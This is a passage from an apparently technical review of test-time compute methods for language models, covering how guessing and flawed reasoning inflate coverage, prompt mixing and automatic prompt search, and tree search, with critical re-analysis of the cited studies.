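For the larger model, the last 990 samples covered only about eight more problems than 990 blind guesses did. Blind guessing has one advantage, since it never repeats an answer and a model often does. For roughly the first hundred guesses, counting 1, 2, 3 and so on did about as well as guessing from the training answers.

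The second dataset was EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as the position a footballer plays. The list contained the common answers to each type of question, and the models answered without a chain of thought. With enough attempts, guessing from the list overtook all four Gemma 2 and Gemini models on a sample of 128 questions. Some question types have few possible answers. For example, the training set has only 52 different answers for playing positions.

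Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give a more extreme example. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% coverage within 8,192 attempts. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ, written here as G(τ). Coverage is a weighted average of this quantity:

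coverage with k samples = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

At k = 1,000, 95% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.3%. A blind guess among 30 equally common answers succeeds 3.3% of the time, so guessing alone can produce near-perfect coverage. Setting τ at 20% would exclude such guesses. Across five kinds of problem that differed from the training examples, the same Qwen model solved 14.9% of the test problems at least 20% of the time, and 1.1% at least 80% of the time. But a high threshold also excludes sound arguments that a model rarely finds, so the measure shows reliability better than it separates reasoning from luck.

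Other researchers restrict how they use coverage. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice benchmarks, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 samples. A 32-sample limit works well for AIME, where random guesses would cover 3% of the problems, but not for a test with four options per question, where they would cover nearly all of them.

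### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a solution that contains real mathematics can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama models and from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and covered 90 AIME problems and samples of 100 from MATH-500 and an olympiad benchmark.

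One AIME problem is to find a ratio of two sums over pairs of subsets. Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven headings, such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", but did no derivation or simplification under them. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

When a learned scorer chose among 256 samples on AIME, the Llama models had a much higher rate of such false positives than the Qwen models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Best-of-N, weighted voting and two kinds of tree search all left a gap between accuracy measured by the answer key and accuracy judged by human readers, and the gap persisted as the number of samples grew.

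Coverage fell more than best-of-N accuracy when human readers did the grading. By the answer key, the largest Qwen model's coverage on AIME was far above its best-of-N accuracy, but the gap was much smaller under human grading. Part of the selection gap on such problems therefore comes from samples that match the answer key but that a good selector would be right to reject.

The exact rates depend on how strict the readers are. In one example, a model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and gave the sum as 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues count this as a false positive, although their instructions let readers overlook minor errors that don't affect the answer. A skipped step is also weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a contradiction, since the model may have been able to supply the missing step.

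*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) has clearer cases. In one, a model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and then wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. Another problem asked for the sum of two numbers, and a model with the wrong pair still got credit because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. Contest problems often ask for such a sum so that every answer is a whole number, which makes coincidences more likely. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents more correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, on olympiad problems. Programs can't yet reliably replace the human readers. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two open models to find the false positives among 453 solutions, all three did poorly.

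### Whether voting makes stated reasoning more faithful

Even a valid chain of thought may not show how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether majority voting affects faithfulness, using 100 GSM8K problems and four models.

The early-answering test compares the answer the model gave after reasoning with the one it gives when asked for the final number alone. A response scores 0 if the two match, because the written steps may have been unnecessary, and 1 if they differ, because the reasoning changed the answer. Mehta averaged these scores over all samples.

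| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it produces several chains of thought and abandons correct answers. This is implausible because each sample is independent. Drawing twenty samples instead of one doesn't change how any of them is generated, so the average score should stay about the same. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large to be chance, so the runs probably differed in some other way. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems, so some data may be missing.

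The single-sample accuracies are also suspiciously low. PaLM reached 74.4% on GSM8K with a vote in 2022, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 should do far better than 78%. The software cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and, when it found no clearly marked answer, took the last number in the text. Cut-off responses and misread answers could account for many of the errors, and a vote could then raise accuracy by correcting faults in the grading.

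The test also measures something narrower than faithfulness: whether writing out the reasoning changes the answer. A model gets the top score if it answers correctly without written steps but reaches a wrong answer with them. It gets zero if it solves an easy problem both ways, even when the written steps are exactly how it reached the answer the second time.

DeepSeek's result is the most informative. In at least 42 of its 100 single responses, the model answered correctly after reasoning where its direct answer had been wrong, so the written steps, or at least the room to write them, helped on those problems. But this isn't evidence about voting, which only chooses among existing responses. Testing whether voting favours faithful reasoning would require comparing the responses that support the winning answer with the rest, and Mehta's averages combine them.

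### What a proof checker can rule out

Guessing distorts large-k coverage on numerical answers more than the other problems do, because even a tiny chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. Faulty derivations add to the distortion. Weak tests mainly affect programming benchmarks. Unfaithful reasoning doesn't affect coverage, because only the final answer is checked.

A proof checker such as Lean's removes the false positives from lucky answers and invalid steps, because it checks every step. This makes w zero in the formula for the ceiling, so further attempts keep helping on any theorem the model has some chance of proving. The checker can't verify whether the explanation a model gives alongside a proof is faithful, but the proof is valid either way.

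A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If the translation into Lean drops a condition or changes a definition, a valid proof may establish the wrong theorem. Wang and colleagues describe this translation as a significant obstacle to using formal proofs more widely.

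## Experiments with varied prompts and automatic prompt search

Changing the prompt changes what the model writes, whereas a checker or selector works on samples that already exist. Some researchers vary the prompt between attempts at the same problem so that the model makes different mistakes. Others use questions with known answers to search for one good prompt, which they apply to every new question.

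### What a mix of prompts can gain or lose

Suppose prompt A solves one problem in 30% of samples and another in 1%, and prompt B has the reverse rates. Twenty samples per problem with prompt A almost always include a correct answer to the first problem but include one to the second only 18% of the time, for an average coverage of 59%. Ten samples with each prompt raise coverage to 97% on both problems, even though the average sample is no more likely to be correct. If prompt B never solved either problem, the mix would still average 53%. Adding a prompt that succeeds on different problems can therefore raise coverage much more than adding a weak prompt lowers it.

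Voting is riskier, because a weak prompt's wrong answers also get votes. With enough samples, a vote over an equal mix of prompts returns the answer with the highest average probability. In the remainder problem, where the correct answer is 12, the original prompt gave 19 with probability 0.4, 17 with 0.3, 12 with 0.2 and 47 with 0.1. Suppose another prompt gives 47 with probability 0.4, 12 with 0.35, 17 with 0.15 and 19 with 0.1. Voting with either prompt alone returns a wrong answer, but in the mix 12 averages 0.275 and beats 19 and 47, which average 0.25 each. Mixing helps here because the most likely wrong answer differs between the prompts. If 19 were the most likely answer under both, mixing would not help.

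A prompt written to be different is often worse than the original. Changing the prompt also does not guarantee variety, as the 2022 self-consistency experiments with reordered examples showed.

### The AIMO 3 study

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested mixed prompts in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3). The contest sets 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and allows one graphics processor and five hours. The system made eight attempts per problem with gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, at temperature 1.0. Each attempt could run Python code, and the system chose its answer by a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident attempts.

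The original prompt describes a general routine of exploring, planning, solving and verifying. The alternatives describe starting from small cases, working backwards from the constraints, classifying the problem, writing code first, or writing equations first.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Runs | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 21 | 39.3 on average |
| Five original, three alternatives | 1 | 40 |
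| Three original, five alternatives | 1 | 40 |
| Two original, six alternatives | 1 | 38 |
| All small cases | 1 | 37 |
| All work backwards | 1 | 39 |
| All classify | 1 | 36 |
| All code first | 3 | 41, 38, 34 |
| All equations first | 1 | 39 |
| All original, with gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 35, 28, 30 |

Nitarach concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the prompt and that more varied prompts make results worse. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for these two models and these prompts. The smaller model averaged 31.0, about eight points lower, and only one of its runs beat the worst baseline run.

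The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Baseline scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so two runs of the same system typically differ by a point or two. Most variants ran only once. The code-first prompt looked like an improvement when it first scored 41, but it scored 38 and 34 when repeated. Reliably detecting a true difference of one point would take about 50 runs of each system, and the contest allowed one submission a day.

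The seven runs that used a single alternative prompt throughout averaged 37.7, about two standard errors below the baseline, so those prompts were probably somewhat weaker. The three mixes averaged 39.3, the same as the baseline. Variety may have made up for the weaker prompts, but three runs are too few to establish that. A mix at a temperature of 0.5, which Nitarach treats as the critical test, scored 36 against 38 for the original prompt at that temperature, but with one run each, that difference is also within the noise.

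The baseline contains a small error. The submission log lists only 18 baseline runs, but the published list has three more scores, 40, 40 and 38, which match the scores of the three mixes. Removing them doesn't change the mean and raises the standard deviation to 1.8.

Nitarach also argues that variety has nothing to offer because the attempts' errors are already negatively correlated. For a problem with v correct answers in N attempts, and p̂ = v/N, the study estimates the correlation as

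ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

All 19 estimates were negative, but this formula can't give any other result. Since v = Np̂, the first term in the numerator equals p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1), and the whole numerator becomes

p̂ × [(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1), whatever the attempts contained. The published estimates match this, with −0.143 for 8 attempts, −0.067 for 16 and −0.5 for 3, along with the values for 5, 7 and 11. Nitarach noticed that −0.5 was the only possible result for three attempts, but every other N also allows only one result. The formula compares each attempt with the average of those same attempts, so if one is above the average, the others must on balance be below it.

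Attempts at one problem with one prompt are independent, so their true correlation is zero. Mixed prompts could reduce only the correlation across problems, which Bay and Yearick found to be substantial in other models' logs. The AIMO 3 estimates contain no information about this correlation.

The contest's hosts reported that at least one of 20 samples from gpt-oss-120b was correct on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than voting solved on average. Nitarach attributes the gap to selection, but some of it may come from the extra samples, since each vote used only eight.

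### Why other experiments found gains from variety

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found that varied prompts raised coverage. They drew 100 samples per problem from GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.6. On the Python tasks in MBPP, coverage was 82.1% with a single prompt and 89.9% when each sample received one of several problem-solving strategies. Assigning random roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", gave 82.6%. Adding lines of nonsense verse gave 81.6%, so arbitrary changes to the prompt were not enough to raise coverage.

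In further experiments, a model first wrote short ideas for solving the problem, and each sample's prompt included one of them. The ideas came either from GPT-4o-mini itself or from a pool of four models.

| Benchmark | Coverage, one prompt | Coverage, own ideas | Coverage, ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |

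The column for the model's own ideas is a fairer test of variety, because the last column also adds knowledge from other models. MMLU-Pro is weak evidence for both columns, because its questions are multiple choice and more varied guesses alone would raise coverage. The budget of 100 samples doesn't include the calls used to generate the ideas.

Wang and colleagues then varied how closely the added text related to the question. Neither ideas about baking nor a word-for-word repeat of the question helped with mathematics or code. Ideas about the problem itself helped most. This fits their theorem, which guarantees a gain in coverage only if success rates differ between prompts and each prompt, used alone, is nearly as good as the original.

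These results are compatible with the AIMO 3 scores, which came from a vote. When Wang and colleagues chose answers to MATH problems by majority vote, varied prompts brought no consistent improvement.

The difference in temperature probably explains less. On HumanEval, Wang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.4, and the best coverage with varied strategies was still 2.6% higher than the best with one prompt. High temperature therefore doesn't make varied prompts redundant for coverage, though Nitarach suggests it does for voting.

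It is less clear whether a realistic selector could turn the extra coverage into correct answers. Wang and colleagues report that the gains remain when a model judges the samples. On mathematics, however, they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten samples the model ranked highest was right, so a user who needs one answer would still have to choose among ten.

### Searching for one good prompt

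Prompt search makes the repeated attempts in advance. It tries many prompts on questions with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. The model can then answer each new question once, without a checker, and any improvement shows up in pass@1.

The main methods follow the same loop. A language model proposes prompts, the system scores them on example questions and keeps the good ones, and the model uses the results to propose more.

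| Method | What the prompt-writing model sees | Scoring | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE (2022) | Example questions and answers | Random subsets of the training questions | The top-scoring few |
| OPRO (2023) | The 20 best prompts so far with their scores, and three examples | One fixed subset | The 20 best |
| Promptbreeder (2023) | Usually an existing prompt and an instruction for changing it | A random batch of 100 questions | The better of two randomly chosen prompts |
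| GEPA (2025) | One prompt, records of its runs and written feedback | A small batch, then a validation set | Prompts that are best on at least one validation question |

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). By default, APE proposes about 50 prompts and skips the step of generating variations on the best ones, because that step added little and the quality of the pool stopped improving after three rounds.

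*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) imitates evolution. It picks two members of a population of prompts and overwrites the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. It also evolves the instructions for altering prompts, so its search method can change too.

DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls, includes an optimiser called MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together and uses earlier scores to choose which combination to test next. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a variant that searches over instructions alone. It draws a random number for each candidate prompt from a Beta distribution based on that prompt's right and wrong answers so far, then tests the prompt with the highest draw on another small batch. This tests prompts with good records more often while still giving those with few tests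 a chance of being picked.

### One round, step by step

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). In the paper's main experiment, one version of Google's PaLM 2-L wrote short instructions and another used them to answer GSM8K questions.

At the start of each round, the prompt-writing model receives earlier instructions and their scores in ascending order, such as "Let's figure it out!" (61) and "Let's solve the problem." (63). It also receives three example questions with their answers, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The software makes this request eight times at a temperature of 1.0 to collect up to eight new instructions.

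The other model then answers about 260 training questions with each instruction, at temperature zero. An instruction's score is the percentage of correct answers. The software adds the new instructions to the list, keeps the 20 with the highest scores and begins the next round.

| Round | New instruction | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Let's solve the problem" | 60.5% |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2% |
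| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3% |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9% |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2% |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The list of earlier scores improved the search. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, without feedback, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set. With the list, the search found "Let's do the math!" after trying at most 48 instructions, and that instruction scored 76.3% on the same test.

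GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt-writing model more than a score. It runs a prompt on a few training questions and collects the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any messages from the grader, such as a compiler error. The prompt-writing model reads these records and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same questions, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool of candidate prompts.

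GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one validation question, favouring prompts that are best on many questions. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck. With Qwen3-8B on four tasks, that rule raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The starting prompt contained only a request for a search query. GEPA's version added the context that an earlier search had already found part of the answer, so the query should target what was still missing. For instance, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question concerned the wider region, the model should search for the region. One prompt can supply this knowledge about the task for every question.

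### How large the gains are

Early searches improved on simple hand-written prompts by amounts that depended heavily on the model. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhou and colleagues then used APE to find a wording that reached 43.0%. Most of the improvement came from getting the model to reason in writing, which needed no search.

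OPRO's best instruction scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test with a version of PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions, compared with 71.8% for the step-by-step phrase. Yang and colleagues chose the instructions for this comparison by test accuracy, which favours their method, but with 1,319 test questions this selection can't account for most of the eight-point gain. With text-bison, which had been trained to follow instructions, the best instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for the step-by-step phrase. An instruction that GPT-4 wrote scored lower than both, at 62.7%.

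Fernando and colleagues report that Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Comparing this with OPRO's 80.2% is risky because the two papers give different results for APE's prompt on PaLM 2-L, 58.8% in one and 77.9% in the other. Differences in test setup can therefore outweigh differences between search methods.

Small changes in wording had large effects on these older models. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but an instruction that combined the two scored 49.4%.

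GEPA's tests used newer models and six tasks, including mathematics, document search and following precise instructions. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for MIPROv2. On the 2025 AIME, it raised accuracy from 49.3% to 59.3%, equivalent to solving three more of the 30 problems. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks while using about a sixth as many rollouts (trial runs of the system on one question). The exception was AIME, where reinforcement learning reached 38% and GEPA 32%.

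### Why scores fall on new questions

Choosing the best-scoring prompt is a form of best-of-N, with prompts in place of answers and accuracy on a small set of questions as the scorer. It has the same weakness, since a prompt can score highest by chance. If 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each gets an independent score on 20 questions, the highest score will average about 91%, although no prompt is better than any other.

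A sound experiment needs three separate sets of questions. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses failures on a training set to guide each revision, a validation set to choose which prompt to keep, and a test set to evaluate only the final prompt.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) found large drops in accuracy between validation and test. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best prompt from a simple search scored 80% in validation on AIME but 48% on the test. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 51.5%. Part of these drops may come from harder test questions. Tripling the search budget on LiveBench Math gave clearer evidence of overfitting, since it raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

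### Replications in 2026

Chen's study focused on the simple search, which shows a model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation questions, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The search uses no feedback and no list of earlier scores, so it is close to random search. Chen compared it with GEPA and MIPROv2 on GEPA's six tasks.

| GPT-4.1 mini | Original GEPA study | Chen's rerun |
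|---|---|---|
| Six-task average, unoptimised | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Six-task average, MIPROv2 | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| Six-task average, GEPA | 65.2% | 61.1% |
| Six-task average, simple search | Not tested | 61.1% |
| AIME 2025, unoptimised | 49.3% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025, GEPA | 59.3% | 48.0% |

GEPA's average gain in the rerun was 10.9 points, close to the original 12.2. But the simple search gained just as much with 55% fewer rollouts. On AIME, it matched GEPA's 48% after 320 rollouts, compared with GEPA's 1,839. GEPA's optimised AIME score in the rerun was lower than the unoptimised score in the original study, which shows how unstable scores on small benchmarks are.

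The tied averages somewhat overstate how well the simple search did. Its first attempt on HoVer, which tests fact-checking across several documents, scored only 45.7%, so Chen reports a run with more than ten times the budget, which scored 54.7%. With the smaller run, its average would have been 59.6%. GEPA also scored higher on HotpotQA (65.0% to 59.0%) and LiveBench Math (64.2% to 59.5%). Reading the records of failed runs may help on such tasks, but these differences are uncertain because each method was run only once.

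*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompt search methods, including APE, OPRO, Promptbreeder and a simplified version of DSPy's method, with about 100 candidate prompts each. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 searches ended with a prompt that scored below the unoptimised one on held-out questions.

The comparison with a coin flip doesn't apply to every task. On HelpSteer2, which asks the model to rate responses, all six methods improved average scores, by up to 6.8 points. The task required ratings in a particular structured format, which Haiku could produce but didn't use by default. On the other three tasks, the searches made little difference and lowered average scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. They also had only 20 training questions, which makes it hard to tell good prompts from lucky ones. *MAGE* (2026) similarly found that, with 30 training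 examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimiser that revised prompts by reflecting on their results.

Zhang and colleagues suggest trying 10 to 20 prompts before a full search and continuing only if the best beats the original by more than two points on 20 held-out questions. This rule picked out the one task of four where search had worked, but they derived it from those same four tasks.

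### Reasoning models

Much of what early searches discovered was how to make a model reason in writing. Reasoning models already do this, so a prompt has less to add on mathematics. None of the five alternative prompts in the AIMO 3 study clearly improved gpt-oss-120b. When *AI Research Preference Models* tuned a prompt for GPT-5 to judge AI research, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.0% on 990 cases, a difference small enough to be chance.

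Prompt optimisation has more room to improve results on tasks that involve searching for information. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* trained one model to write prompts for another, fixed model. The prompts raised the share of needed documents that the fixed model found on HoVer by 7.3 points and its answer score on HotpotQA by 11.0 points, but brought little benefit on GSM8K. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that optimised prompts could also beat careful hand-written ones on scientific reasoning, though the gains depended on the model.

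A prompt can still greatly lower a reasoning model's score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a misleading prompt for GPT-5 mini. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut its AIME accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer, and there was no evidence that the model's mathematics had become worse. Some gains from prompt search, such as those on HelpSteer2, may likewise come mainly from format.

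### Spreading the cost of a search

A vote has to pay for its extra samples on every question, whereas a search pays once. Suppose a search costs S dollars, an ordinary call costs c, and the new prompt adds d to each call because it is longer. If the new prompt is as accurate as a vote over k samples with the old one, the search becomes cheaper after

S / [(k − 1)c − d] questions

Chen's GEPA runs cost an average of $11.34, including the final test. With c at $0.002, d at $0.0008 and eight votes, the search pays for itself after about 860 questions.

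A benchmark may have too few test questions to spread the search's compute over. OPRO's default of 200 rounds with eight instructions each needs up to about 420,000 answers to training questions, or 318 for every question in the GSM8K test set. Stopping after round 6 would have needed about ten per test question and captured most of the gain. GEPA's 1,839 rollouts for AIME amount to 61 for each of the 30 test problems, so anyone who wanted only those 30 answers could have used a similar number of runs to take a large vote on each problem.

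GEPA can also search directly on the user's own problems, which makes it a form of repeated sampling with feedback. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on programs for an AMD processor, scoring each program by how fully it used the hardware. Ten rounds of ordinary revision reached an average of 4.3%, while the best programs from the whole search reached 30.5%. A single prompt from the search, again with ten rounds of revision, reached 26.9%. One reusable prompt therefore accounted for most of the gain, although the search had tuned it on the same tasks.

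When a prompt is used many times, its length can affect the total cost more than the search that found it. Chen's HotpotQA prompts were 2,105 tokens long with GEPA and 591 with the simple search. At $0.40 per million input tokens, the longer prompt costs about $600 more over a million questions, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

The savings also depend on how long the prompt remains useful. Some prompts transfer well to other models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from optimising for it directly. In OPRO's tests on PaLM 2-L, however, the wording that APE found for InstructGPT scored 13 points below the ordinary step-by-step phrase. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the six methods that had improved Haiku's HelpSteer2 scores did not improve Amazon Nova Lite's.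 They recommend testing again after every model update, so the savings from a search may have to cover its cost before the next model arrives.

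## Experiments with tree search and planning

A prompt found by search affects a response only at its start. Tree search intervenes while the model is still working.

### Tree of Thoughts on one game

Any tree search needs partial solutions, a way to propose next steps, a scorer, and a rule for choosing which partial solutions to extend. In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, Li (2025) describes how a language model can propose steps, score the results, and predict what a step leads to.

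In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to score them. In the Game of 24, a partial solution is the list of equations so far and the remaining numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 proposes several first steps in one response. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.

GPT-4 then evaluates each set of remaining numbers three times, trying a few combinations and answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" on whether the set can reach 24. The software converts these answers into a score and keeps the five best partial solutions. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so an accurate evaluation should rule out that branch. The other branch continues with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and ends with 4 × 6 = 24.

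This rule is called breadth-first search because it advances all the surviving branches together. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch as far as possible. When GPT-4 rated one of the remaining clues impossible to fill, the software went back a step and tried the next candidate.

### Beam search with a process reward model

Beam search also keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. Many systems score them with a process reward model, a reward model trained to judge single steps of reasoning. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, set out the procedure, which might run as follows with a budget of eight new steps per round:

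1. The model writes eight different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores all eight, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each of the two, which makes eight longer partial solutions.
4. The software scores these, keeps the best two and deletes the rest, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.
5. The software returns the complete solution with the highest score.

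A process reward model's score is only a rough guide to whether a partial solution is worth continuing. These models typically learn from labels that mark steps as right or wrong. If those labels depend on whether a stronger model could finish the solution, a partial solution may score highly even though the weaker model in use will probably fail to finish it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch that it neglected earlier. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied it to language models in a method called RAP (Reasoning via Planning). Each iteration has four phases:

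1. **Selection.** Starting from the original problem, the software moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each level, until it reaches a partial solution with no continuations yet.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next steps and predicts the situation that each would produce.
3. **Simulation.** From one of these, the model continues to the end of a solution, taking the step with the best immediate score each time.
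4. **Back-propagation.** The software uses the scores along this path to update its estimate of every step on it.

In the selection phase, the software chooses the step a from situation s that maximises

Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking step a in situation s, N(s) is the number of times the search has already visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken a from s. The constant w sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

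Suppose the search has visited a situation ten times. It took step A eight times, with an estimated value of 0.7, and step B twice, with an estimated value of 0.5. With w = 1, A scores 0.7 + 0.54 = 1.24 and B scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search takes B. If B's estimate stays at 0.5, the search takes B twice more before returning to A.

RAP uses the language model to predict the consequences of each step. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), introduced in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), is designed for agents and carries out the steps in a real environment, such as a search tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same selection formula for LATS and suggests budgets of 50 to 200 iterations. According to *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), LATS estimates the value of a situation by combining a model's score with a measure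 of how often the model proposed the same step, and these estimates can be noisy.

### The original gains

The first experiments reported large improvements, all on models from 2023 or earlier.

| Method and task | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | GPT-4 | 4.0% | 49% (any of 100 correct) | 74% |
| RAP, Blocksworld, 4-step plans | LLaMA-33B | 2% | 7% (any of 10 correct) | 88% (20 iterations) |
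| RAP, Blocksworld, 6-step plans | LLaMA-33B | 0% | 0% (any of 10 correct) | 42% (20 iterations) |
| RAP, GSM8K | LLaMA-33B | 29.4% | 46.8% (vote over 10) | 51.6% (10 iterations and a vote) |
| LATS, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 38% (best of 50) | 63% (50 trajectories) |

The most useful comparison for Tree of Thoughts is with 100 attempts per game, because a program can check the answers, so a user could sample 100 chains of thought and keep a correct one. Tree of Thoughts solved 25 more of the 100 games. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the 100 chains (5,500 against 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 per game against $0.47). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search visited about 70 partial solutions with four calls each, or 280 calls per game. The true number may be lower, because one call can propose several steps.

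The search helped because about 60% of chains of thought made the game unwinnable, or broke its rules, with their first equation. Even when it kept only one partial solution at each step, the search solved 45% of the games, nearly as many as 100 complete attempts per game did.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether proposing steps or scoring them mattered more, by replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. The search solved 64% of the games with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, 31% with GPT-3.5 as the proposer, and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both roles. On this task, success depended mainly on the quality of the proposed steps. Tree of Thoughts also helped little where GPT-4 was already strong. On 100 GSM8K questions, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 86% for a single chain of thought.

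RAP's results on Blocksworld are harder to interpret. In this puzzle, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Hao and colleagues gave the search a list of the legal moves in each situation and a reward based on how many of the goal's conditions it met. The ordinary chain of thought had neither, so part of the gain came from outside the model. Ten iterations are also not equivalent to ten samples, since each iteration involves several proposals and predictions. On GSM8K, where no program supplied legal moves, RAP's lead over a ten-sample vote was only 4.8 points.

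LATS also had outside help. In its HotpotQA experiments, the environment reported whether a submitted answer was correct.

### How accurate the scorer must be

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result or a scorer can accurately tell good partial solutions from bad ones. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Ziru Chen and colleagues tested how accurate the scorer needs to be. They simulated scorers of different accuracy by consulting the correct answers and adding a controlled rate of error, then compared tree search with reranking complete answers. On database queries and mathematics problems, tree search needed a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to do significantly better than reranking. The language models they tested as scorers were less accurate than this,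 and with them tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the alternatives and brought negligible gains.

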